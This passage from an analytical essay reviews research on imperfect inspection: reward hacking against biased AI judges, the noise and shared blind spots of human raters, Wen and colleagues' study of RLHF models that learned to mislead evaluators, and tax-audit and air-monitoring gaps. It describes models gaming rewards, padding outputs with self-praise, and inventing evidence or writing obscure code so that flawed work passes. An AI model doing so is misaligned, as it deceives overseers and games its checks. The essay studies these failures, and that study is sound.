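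Other results in the same paper are reasons for caution about this apparent tolerance. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, dropped to zero when the verdicts on 30% of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Qwen reached a peak of 70.21% with a reward that did not depend on the answer. The reward was 0.025 for each of 40 phrases, such as "we know that", that appeared in the reasoning. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. If so, the 40% result shows less about learning from bad verdicts than it seems to.

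The phrase reward is also an extreme case of a planted systematic error. Eventually, the model kept going back over its reasoning to collect more phrases, varied the wording enough to avoid a penalty for repetition, and ran out of space before giving its answer.

The model may also have seen the test problems during training. Gupta and Joshi describe work in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative of this model, could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Training with random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The arithmetic experiments avoid this problem because they use freshly generated sums.

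Researchers also disagree about which random errors are worst. Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they thought reversing single answers would only slow training down. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of models that write code, suggests the opposite. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing 10% of single verdicts in that study lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2. When the study varied the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, the peak score was 0.892 with both at 5%, 0.878 with wrong acceptances at 50%, and 0.896 with wrong rejections at 50%. It fell to 0.781 only when both were at 50%. Most of these figures come from a single run, and a peak is a run's highest score, so they probably make the noisy checkers look better than they are.

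### Biases planted in an AI judge

Unlike sums, much of what people inspect has no right answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI judge that scores open-ended work. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench). One AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a second checked only for a particular habit and added 0.5 if it was present. The four habits were certain words, polite closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid format. Each was tested on both datasets, for a total of eight runs.

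Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step by which the bonus was clearly inflating the average score and the habit was common among the top-scoring answers. They also used an odds ratio to measure how the habit related to success over the first 60 steps. This ratio divides the odds of seeing the habit in a successful answer by the odds of seeing it in an unsuccessful one, so a value below 1 means the habit was more common in unsuccessful answers.

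| Tasks | Rewarded habit | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite closings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Polite closings | Never | – |
| Health | Rigid format | Never | – |

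Within each collection, the lower the odds ratio, the later exploitation began. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments, where what happened to a trigger also depended on whether it appeared alongside good work, although six runs are few. The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of exploitation from step 133 to step 70 for certain words in health answers, but only from step 316 to step 262 for the rigid format.

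Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. On a test of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with no planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. If the runs had stopped at step 400, self-praise would have looked harmless. "Never" in the table means only that the model hadn't exploited the habit by the end of the run, and Wang and colleagues suspect it would have with longer training. The same caution applies to the harmless phrases in the arithmetic experiments, because those runs lasted at most 300 steps.

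The measure of true quality is less reliable here than in arithmetic, because the judge without the planted bias is an AI model with its own biases. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its scores by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

### Errors that nobody planted

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than the error rate. Wrong acceptances that the learner can trigger do the most damage, as in the arithmetic experiments, while systematic errors that it can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. For example, when researchers replaced answer keys with a model's own typical mistakes, the model lost 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

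Naturally occurring errors have had little effect on training in some experiments and made it collapse in others. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a standard set of programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs through. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. Each weak test had a different flaw, so there may have been no single trick for the model to learn. Training against AI judges has gone worse. One judge tended to reward phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:". Against another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into blank answers.

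Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The few comparisons with other model families suggest that the choice of family matters. In one study, six models learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, were cheating within 100 steps of further training, while Llama-3.1-8B and the others did so rarely or never.

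## Studies of human evaluators

In a planted-error experiment, researchers know exactly what the inspector gets wrong, but with human evaluators they have to find this out, for example by having several people judge the same item or one person judge it twice.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, studied variation between judgements that ought to be identical. Two doctors who diagnose identical patients differently are an example of noise, and so is a doctor whose decisions depend on the time of day. Bias, by contrast, is error in a consistent direction. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, apply the book's three kinds of noise to people who score grant applications:

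- Level noise is a difference in overall strictness. Some reviewers give lower scores than others, whatever the application.
- Pattern noise is a difference in what people are strict about. One reviewer may be harsher than colleagues on quantitative proposals, and another on qualitative ones.
- Occasion noise is variation within one person, who might score the same application differently on another day.

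*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that explains the book to cancer doctors, gives the formula

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

where system noise is the total and occasion noise counts as part of pattern noise. The rest of the pattern noise is stable, meaning that the same person would do the same thing again.

Suppose Maria scores a short answer 5 out of 10 and a long one 9, while Tom scores both 5. Maria's average is 7 and Tom's is 5, so each is 1 point from their joint average, and the level noise is 1. If they differed only in strictness, Maria would score both answers 2 points higher than Tom, but the actual gaps are 0 and 4. Each score is therefore 1 point away from where strictness alone would put it, so the pattern noise is also 1, and system noise² is 2. Maria's 9 may reflect a stable pattern that she would repeat next week, or occasion noise from a generous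 mood. Distinguishing the two requires more than one round of scoring.

A stable pattern of errors can act as random noise when work is spread across reviewers, and as a blind spot when one reviewer checks all of a learner's work. Consider a team of ten reviewers and ten equally common kinds of bug, where each reviewer always misses a different kind and catches the rest. If a manager assigns every change to a random reviewer, the pool misses 10% of bugs at random, as Ruth does. With the earlier penalty of 20 and inspection rate of 10%, the expected penalty for any bug is 1.8, which outweighs the gain of 1. But an author whose work always goes to the same reviewer has an expected penalty of zero for the kind of bug that reviewer misses.

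If all ten reviewers missed the same kind of bug, they would never disagree, and a study of noise would find nothing wrong.

| Source of error | What a study of noise finds | Effect on a learner that always faces one inspector | Effect on a learner that faces a random member of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Noise | Verdicts that are stricter or more lenient throughout | Random error |
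| Stable pattern | Noise | Systematic error, perhaps a blind spot | Close to random error |
| Occasion noise | Noise | Random error | Random error |
| Mistakes everyone shares | Nothing | Systematic error, perhaps a blind spot | Systematic error, perhaps a blind spot |

Fitting a reward model to many people's ratings dilutes any one person's quirks, much as random assignment does. This depends on many people rating each kind of output. If only one contractor rates answers about a specialised subject, that person's consistent quirks enter the reward for those answers undiluted.

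Averaging over raters removes noise but not bias, and averaging over answers can hide the bias. If a pool of raters overrates long answers by 2 points and underrates short ones by 2 points, its average bias across equal numbers of each is zero, but a model trained on those ratings would still learn that long answers get higher scores.

### The same rater, twice

Repeated judgements show how much of a person's error is occasion noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants rejudged 75 of the pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). Agreement was 74% for pairs where they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

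If each choice had the same independent chance of departing from a person's settled preference, that chance would be about 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That is a lot of random error, but far from enough to bring J to zero. However, the sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same". People were also less consistent about close calls, which is somewhat reassuring because a mistake between two nearly equal answers matters little.

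In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated items in existing collections of ratings. In one, PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated identical or nearly identical exchanges. In about 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, a spread that no feature of the greeting seems likely to explain.

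Their figure for a second collection, PluriHarms, is 36%, but in four of the seven prompt pairs behind it, the two prompts differed in meaning, so people had good reason to score them differently. For the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, about 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that this inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If careless raters are also lenient, including their scores makes the average more permissive. But the scale may explain part of this correlation, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

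People can be much more consistent on other tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high consistency when people rated how similar two AI answers were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. When the two answers were identical, raters gave the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. Judging similarity is probably easier than judging quality or harm, so no single rate of occasion noise will apply to all inspection tasks.

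### How far raters share their mistakes

A perfectly consistent rater can still repeat the same mistakes. In a pool of raters, the important mistakes are the ones they share, and these are harder to measure.

Most studies report only agreement among raters. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each AI response, and all five agreed on about a quarter of them. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.33. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) found level and pattern noise even in simple questions about everyday situations. The choice of labels changed ChatGPT's estimated score by more than 4%. Much of this disagreement could come from individual quirks, which pooling would dilute. But agreement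 doesn't establish accuracy, because five raters who agree may all have missed the same fault.

The largest of these datasets comes from outside AI: Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications from four Norwegian funders. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how much reviewers disagreed. Differences between applications accounted for 24.1%, and 55.2% was unexplained. The 3.1% figure suggests that replacing a few unusual reviewers wouldn't help much, but reviewers may still have stable patterns. A reviewer who is harsh only on certain kinds of proposal would contribute mostly to the unexplained part, along with occasion noise.

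*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence about shared mistakes, because the researchers knew the right answers. Evaluators judged whether AI-written programs were correct. Different evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If the errors had been random in the sense used here, the evaluators would have agreed only to the extent that each tracked the truth, and their verdicts would have correlated with each other at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24.

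Wen and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it suggests that much of their evaluators' error was systematic, because something about the programs other than correctness influenced different people in the same way. Some of this influence may be reasonable. A program that fails one test out of 34 counts as incorrect, just like one that fails them all, and evaluators may sensibly have judged the first less harshly. Still, adding similar evaluators would have removed much less error than the usual formulas for averaging imply.

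### Which features win approval

Some errors that evaluators share have known triggers. Wen and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive (Hosking and colleagues), agreed with the person's own views (Sharma and colleagues) or were long (Kabir and colleagues). A model in training can easily produce all three features. Wen and colleagues also cite a study by Singhal and colleagues (2023), in which a model trained on a reward derived from Stack Exchange votes wrote longer answers of lower quality.

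*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test based on a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). This fits the idea that training reinforces what sounds good, but higher ratings alone don't show that any evaluator mistook a false statement for a true one.

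Wording can also act as a trigger. One rater in PluriHarms gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request is just as dangerous but sounds like an engineering task. Ghafouri and colleagues present this as their most striking case, so it is weak evidence of how common such lapses are. If many raters reacted the same way, technical phrasing would be a blind spot for the whole pool.

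How people read may explain some of what they miss. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked raters' mouse movements as they compared two AI answers. The raters reread an answer in about half of all trials, usually the one they went on to choose, and rarely looked back at the prompt. A rater who doesn't return to the prompt could easily miss that an answer ignores part of it. The tracking data can't show whether raters reread an answer because they already preferred it or came to prefer it by rereading.

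In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI judges chose the answers with personal information substantially more often than users did. When the answering model was instructed to use as much personal information as possible, users preferred the answer without any in 49% of comparisons and the personalised one in 35%. Training a model on such a judge's verdicts might make it keep mentioning facts about its users, even though many of them dislike this.

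### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

A natural response to these biases is to give people more time and better information. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested in *Confirmation Bias* whether this helps people judge AI answers to questions outside their expertise.

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to an AI model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when participants hadn't talked to the model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

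People who answer the questions they know and accept a model's answers to the rest can score well without any real checking. Suppose each question has two possible answers, a person knows 40% of them, and the model gets 75% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone would score 70% by guessing on the rest, and the model alone would score 75%. Together they would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%. This high overall score hides a blind spot, because the person accepts every mistake the model makes on the questions they don't know.

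In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them also read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. The model alone got 75% right. People who only talked to it got 69%, which was significantly worse. Those who also read the arguments got 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score.

In the main experiment, which gave people more time, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated which of two answers was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". After about 20 minutes of online research,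 they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer.

The suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and the difference wasn't significant. GPT-4 had answered 75% correctly, so accepting all of its answers without research would have worked at least as well as what either group did.

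When GPT-4 was wrong, participants' confidence shifted towards its answer after they saw it, and shifted further after they did their research. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", one wrote about a legal question.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Their evidence also fits a more charitable explanation. Someone who searches carefully and finds no contradiction has some reason to become more confident, as long as such a search would usually expose a mistake. These searches often couldn't do that. On the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The distinction matters little for a learner, because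 the wrong answer is accepted under either explanation.

The participants showed some sensitivity to the errors, moving less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. They were laypeople judging specialist subjects, and Recchia and colleagues note that the bias may be weaker among experts or under stronger methods of supervision. But the experiment is good evidence that extra time doesn't automatically correct a systematic error.

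### Why people miss more faults when faults are rare

GPT-4's answers in that experiment were wrong a quarter of the time. Someone inspecting a well-trained system may see far fewer errors, and people tend to miss rare things when they search for them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Some of these misses may have come from hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that this rise in misses largely disappeared in a similar task when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in Correctable Search*, found that people still often missed some types of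 rare target.

If the same is true of AI outputs, inspection gets weaker as compliance improves. For example, an author might gain 1 from a violation and lose 20 if an inspector catches it, with inspectors looking at 7% of the work. With the miss rates from the visual search experiment, the expected penalty is 1.30 when half of the work is faulty, 1.18 when a tenth is, and 0.98 when a hundredth is. The last figure is below the gain of 1, so the penalty stops deterring violations once they are that rare. Authors would then begin to violate again, and faults would settle at a low level instead of disappearing.

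In these calculations, the rarity of flaws acts like random error that becomes more frequent as the work improves. A higher inspection rate would make up for it, as it would not for a blind spot.

The effect would be more dangerous if it applied to each kind of fault separately. Training removes the faults that inspectors catch most easily and leaves ones they seldom encounter, so they might get worse at spotting the faults that remain. This is an extrapolation from pictures of tools to text and code, where inspectors have to reason as well as look, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

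### Training a model against human approval

These studies show that people make systematic errors, but the participants mostly judged systems that had not been trained to win their approval. Wen and colleagues instead trained models on stand-ins for human approval, then had people judge outputs from before and after training.

The study used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Llama-2-7B answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote the programs. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

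The question-answering model was trained separately with two reward models. One was task-specific and fitted to people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. The other was general and fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different AI models. There weren't enough human ratings to fit a reward model for programming, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests supplied with its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had usually checked programs by running a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average.

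Thirty-five freelancers, all experienced readers, evaluated the answers to questions, and 10 students who knew Python evaluated the programs. The freelancers had 3 minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, while the students had 10 minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after training. In the table, wrong acceptance covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

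| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' total error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Assuming about half the answers were wrong, their J fell from about 0.14 to about −0.17.

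As with Simon, accuracy fell because the outputs had changed, not because the evaluators tried less hard. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. The original question-answering model often argued for both sides or quoted irrelevant text. After training, it argued for one side and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote fewer separate functions and more tangled code, so the evaluators had to rely more on their tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

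In a control run that used true correctness as the reward, correctness rose and wrong acceptance increased far less than with the flawed rewards. This is evidence that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger increase in wrong acceptance.

### How much of the result the set-up built in

The programming result is partly circular. Wen and colleagues noticed that people rely on a few simple tests, rewarded a model for passing simple tests, and found that its programs passed people's simple tests. This is close to a planted error, except that they copied the error from real evaluators. The result shows that the evaluators had a real weakness that a learner could exploit, but not that a learner would find it from people's own verdicts, which might also have penalised the tangled code.

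The reward, based on two simple tests, may imitate a hurried programmer fairly well. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators, and the model never saw the tests that the evaluators wrote. But the reward can match people well on ordinary programs and still differ from them on the programs that training produces.

The question-answering result has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that neither reward model was given the passage the question was about, so neither could check whether an answer was true. The model being trained was given only a short extract, and they estimate that 86–88% of these extracts didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Training under these conditions can make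 a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the learner and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and had the learner reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it stayed near 50% in the original study. When they withheld the full passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

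Wen and colleagues replied in a discussion published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that truncating long inputs is common in training software. The first argument has some force, since many raters judge answers without reading all the sources. But their own evaluators could consult the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The original paper also described its methods as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction.

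The critique does not change the finding that human evaluators accepted 65.1% of the trained model's wrong answers. It does weaken the claim that ordinary training on human feedback would produce such a model. The theory of selection would also predict the result of the corrected run, since the full passages made it possible for the model to succeed honestly.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, the runs with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. They suspect that a limit on program length encouraged dense code, but they haven't tested this. They accept that production systems have learned to mislead people when developers optimised for users' reactions, a problem that became widely known when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. It therefore remains uncertain how often models learn to mislead paid raters under realistic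 conditions. A stronger test would give the model and the raters the full passages, use the raters' verdicts as the reward, and measure how often the same raters accept wrong answers before and after training.

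## Evidence from inspection in the field

Outside the laboratory, nobody plants errors for inspectors to find or has a complete list of the real ones, so researchers can detect what inspectors miss only by measuring the same thing another way. Economists have done this for US tax audits, using accounts that many people disclosed after auditors had missed them, and for air pollution, using satellite measurements from days when ground monitors were off.

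### What random tax audits found

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income people fail to report. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) pools 105,167 of these audits from tax years 2006 to 2013. The sample over-represents high earners, with 12,003 taxpayers in the top 1%, so the results are weighted to represent everyone who files a return. The study counts unreported income as evasion whether or not the taxpayer meant to hide it.

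The auditors found that taxpayers had left out 4.0% of their income overall. The rate was about 4% to 5% across most of the income distribution but fell sharply near the top, to 0.6% for the richest 0.01%. Either the very rich were unusually honest, or the auditors were missing income they had left out.

The types of income are a clue. Employers report wages directly to the IRS, so wages are hard to hide. The richest taxpayers get much more of their income from private businesses and capital gains, which the IRS receives less information about, so we would expect them to under-report more. Auditors also found that 37% of income from sole proprietorships (businesses with one owner and no separate legal existence) was unreported, compared with 5% of income from partnerships and similar firms, even though outsiders report little to the IRS about either kind.

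Guyton and colleagues also looked at the IRS's ordinary audits, which target people it suspects. Between 2007 and 2013, these audits covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and found an average of $967 million a year in extra tax from that group. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would be 1.2% of the tax the group owed. The estimate from the random audits was less than 0.05%. That estimate has a wide margin of error, but it should be far higher than 1.2% because it covers the whole group, including the people the ordinary audits didn't examine.

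### What the auditors had missed

In 2008, the US government began a crackdown on hidden foreign accounts. Some foreign banks handed over records, and from 2009 taxpayers could come forward, pay penalties and avoid prosecution. Guyton and colleagues matched a list of 50,020 people who came forward to their tax returns. They made a second list of 31,752 people who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011, most of whom had probably been evading tax on it. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% were on at least one list.

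Some of these people had already been through a random audit. In 98 cases, the auditor had specifically checked whether a person who later joined the disclosure programme was reporting foreign accounts properly. The auditors found a problem in fewer than five. That is a miss rate of about 96% or more, but the sample is small and the rate is probably too high, because people whose accounts an auditor had found would have had less to disclose later. Guyton and colleagues therefore also checked the full random sample, and found that the share of top earners whom auditors caught with undeclared foreign accounts was still much smaller than the share on the lists.

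If ordinary audits missed foreign accounts as often, a 17% chance of an audit would give someone in the top 0.01% less than a 1% chance of being caught each year. Doubling the number of audits would raise this to about 1.4% at most. The IRS also runs some specialised audits for this kind of evasion, so the real chance was probably higher.

The second gap involved pass-through businesses, which pay no corporate income tax because their profits count as their owners' income. Such a business tells each owner how much profit to declare. Auditors could check whether an owner had copied this figure correctly, but they seldom examined the business's return to see whether the figure was right. Among the highest earners, about 45% of reported income came through such businesses.

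For comparison, Guyton and colleagues used a separate set of random audits from 2003 and 2004, which covered 4,515 S corporations (a common type of pass-through business). Those auditors examined the businesses themselves and found that 19.5% of net business income was missing. The audits of individuals had found only 4.6% missing from S corporation and partnership income.

The business audits may also have missed some unreported income. For large S corporations whose owners were in the top 0.1%, auditors found that only about 5% of income was unreported. But when the IRS later required people to disclose a tax scheme in which a business pays "insurance" premiums to an offshore company with the same owner, these owners were especially likely to be using it. For this reason, Guyton and colleagues treat the business audit estimates as a lower bound on unreported income.

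The IRS chose whom to audit at random, much as Calvo and Wellisz would recommend, so taxpayers could not predict whether they would be audited. But the auditors' mistakes were systematic, and taxpayers or their advisers could predict fairly well what an auditor would not check.

### Inferring missed evasion from differences between auditors

The IRS has long known that its auditors miss things, and it corrects for this with detection-controlled estimation, a method that goes back to work by the economist Jonathan Feinstein in 1991. When some auditors find much more than others in similar cases, the method uses the difference to estimate how much the others are missing.

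Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, illustrate the method with an invented example. Suppose 10% of auditors find all evasion and the other 90% find only a fifth of it. If every taxpayer has evaded $100, the thorough auditors find $100 per case, the typical ones find $20, and the average is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = $28

The true total is therefore about 3.6 times (100/28) what the auditors found. In the real data, the most thorough auditors found about three times as much as the average one. For 2008 to 2013, auditors found that 3.8% of income was unreported, and the method added another 6.9%, for a total of 10.7%.

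This calculation assumes that auditors get their cases more or less at random and that some auditors find everything. If cases aren't assigned at random, the "thorough" auditors may just have had taxpayers who evaded more. The auditors who find the most may also be overzealous, as Reck and colleagues acknowledge, and count some lawful behaviour as evasion. The method would then treat their wrong rejections as wrong acceptances by other auditors.

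The second assumption fails if every auditor misses the same thing. Suppose each taxpayer in the example has also hidden $50 in a foreign account that no auditor finds. The thorough auditors still report $100 and the typical ones $20, so the estimate is still $100, although the true amount is now $150. The auditors' results would be the same if the hidden sum were $5,000.

Guyton and colleagues conclude that auditors found foreign accounts too rarely for differences between auditors to reveal how many there were. Whether anyone examined a pass-through business depended mainly on official procedures and the type of business, so even the best auditors often didn't look. The method can estimate evasion that some auditors catch and others miss, but like a study of noise among raters, it can't detect mistakes that everyone makes.

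### How much evasion was missing

Showing that auditors missed something is much easier than estimating how much they missed. Guyton and colleagues had no representative sample with full checks of foreign accounts and pass-through businesses, so they combined the evidence under three sets of assumptions. In the benchmark set, for example, they assume that Americans held about $1.06 trillion in tax havens in 2007 and hid 95% of it from the IRS. These figures exclude the correction for differences between auditors.

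| Estimate | Share of the top 1%'s income that they did not report | Top 1%'s share of all unreported income |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits alone | 2.3% | 11.4% |
| Low assumptions | 5.6% | 20.7% |
| Benchmark | 9.2% | 33.0% |
| High assumptions | 14.9% | 44.2% |

Total unreported income rises by only 11% to 29%, because the correction falls mostly on a small group. Someone who looked only at the national total could easily overlook the correction.

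Gerald Auten and David Splinter, economists who have produced rival estimates of US inequality, argued in 2021 that an early version of the study had an "inherent upward bias" at the top. They objected in part to the correction for differences between auditors, which multiplied everyone's detected evasion by similar factors. In the example above, if a thorough auditor had found all $100 of a taxpayer's evasion, the correction would still raise it to about $357, and the taxpayer might wrongly appear among the richest evaders.

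Reck and colleagues replied that the method also errs in the opposite direction. In the example, it assigns about $71 instead of $100 to the nine in ten taxpayers who have a typical auditor. Reck and colleagues saw no reason to assume that the upward errors would outweigh the downward ones. However, when they tried their critics' alternative on the actual audits, it did lower estimated evasion in the top 1%, and they conceded that their own method might overstate evasion at the very top. They also objected that Auten and Splinter had chosen their multipliers without evidence.

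The critics had a point about the size of the estimates. The first version of the paper (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) put unreported income in the top 1% at more than 20%. The 2025 version's benchmark estimate, with the correction for auditors included, is 17.1%. The estimate ranges from 14.1% to 21.8% under the paper's low and high assumptions about foreign accounts and pass-through businesses. Other ways of distributing the correction would widen that range.

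But according to Reck and colleagues, the comment did not dispute that random audits miss a lot of evasion at the top. In a later exchange, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Auten and Splinter defended their approach by saying that it fits many years of audit data. That is a good argument about the kinds of evasion that auditors can find, but an estimate that fits the audit data will also leave out whatever the auditors missed, so the argument can't settle a dispute about undetectable evasion.

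Write-Off: The Tax Blog's *New Research Suggests IRS Underestimates Tax Evasion by Wealthiest Filers* accepted the point about blind spots but questioned whether closing them would pay, because untangling complex businesses in many countries is expensive and the returns might diminish quickly. Guyton and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which audits of complex partnerships brought in $20 for every dollar spent, compared with $10 for simple ones. The $20 figure is encouraging, but it is an average for the cases the IRS chose to pursue, and further audits might bring in less.

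Guyton and colleagues stress that these limits come from the audit procedures used from 2006 to 2013 and are not inherent in random audits. Foreign banks began reporting Americans' accounts to the IRS in 2014, which should have narrowed the first gap. The second may have grown, because the audit rate for pass-through businesses fell by more than 80% between 2011 and 2019, to about 0.05%.

### Air monitors that run on a published schedule

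Some US air-quality monitors had a gap in when they checked, whereas the auditors' gap was in what they checked. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, because technicians had to collect the filters by hand. By the EPA's 1993 figures, this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. Every year, the EPA published a calendar of the days these monitors would run. Calvo and Wellisz's theory would predict trouble, since their guarantee fails when workers know in advance when someone will be watching.

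*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six. The satellite data provide an estimate of particle concentration based on how much sunlight the particles block. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle moves through the days of the week.

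Zou made several further checks:

- Around sites that monitored every day, there was no six-day pattern.
- Over 800 monitors measured pollutants with no legal limit, mostly on the same schedule. There was no gap around these either.
- At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor was running and disappeared afterwards. Pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the others.

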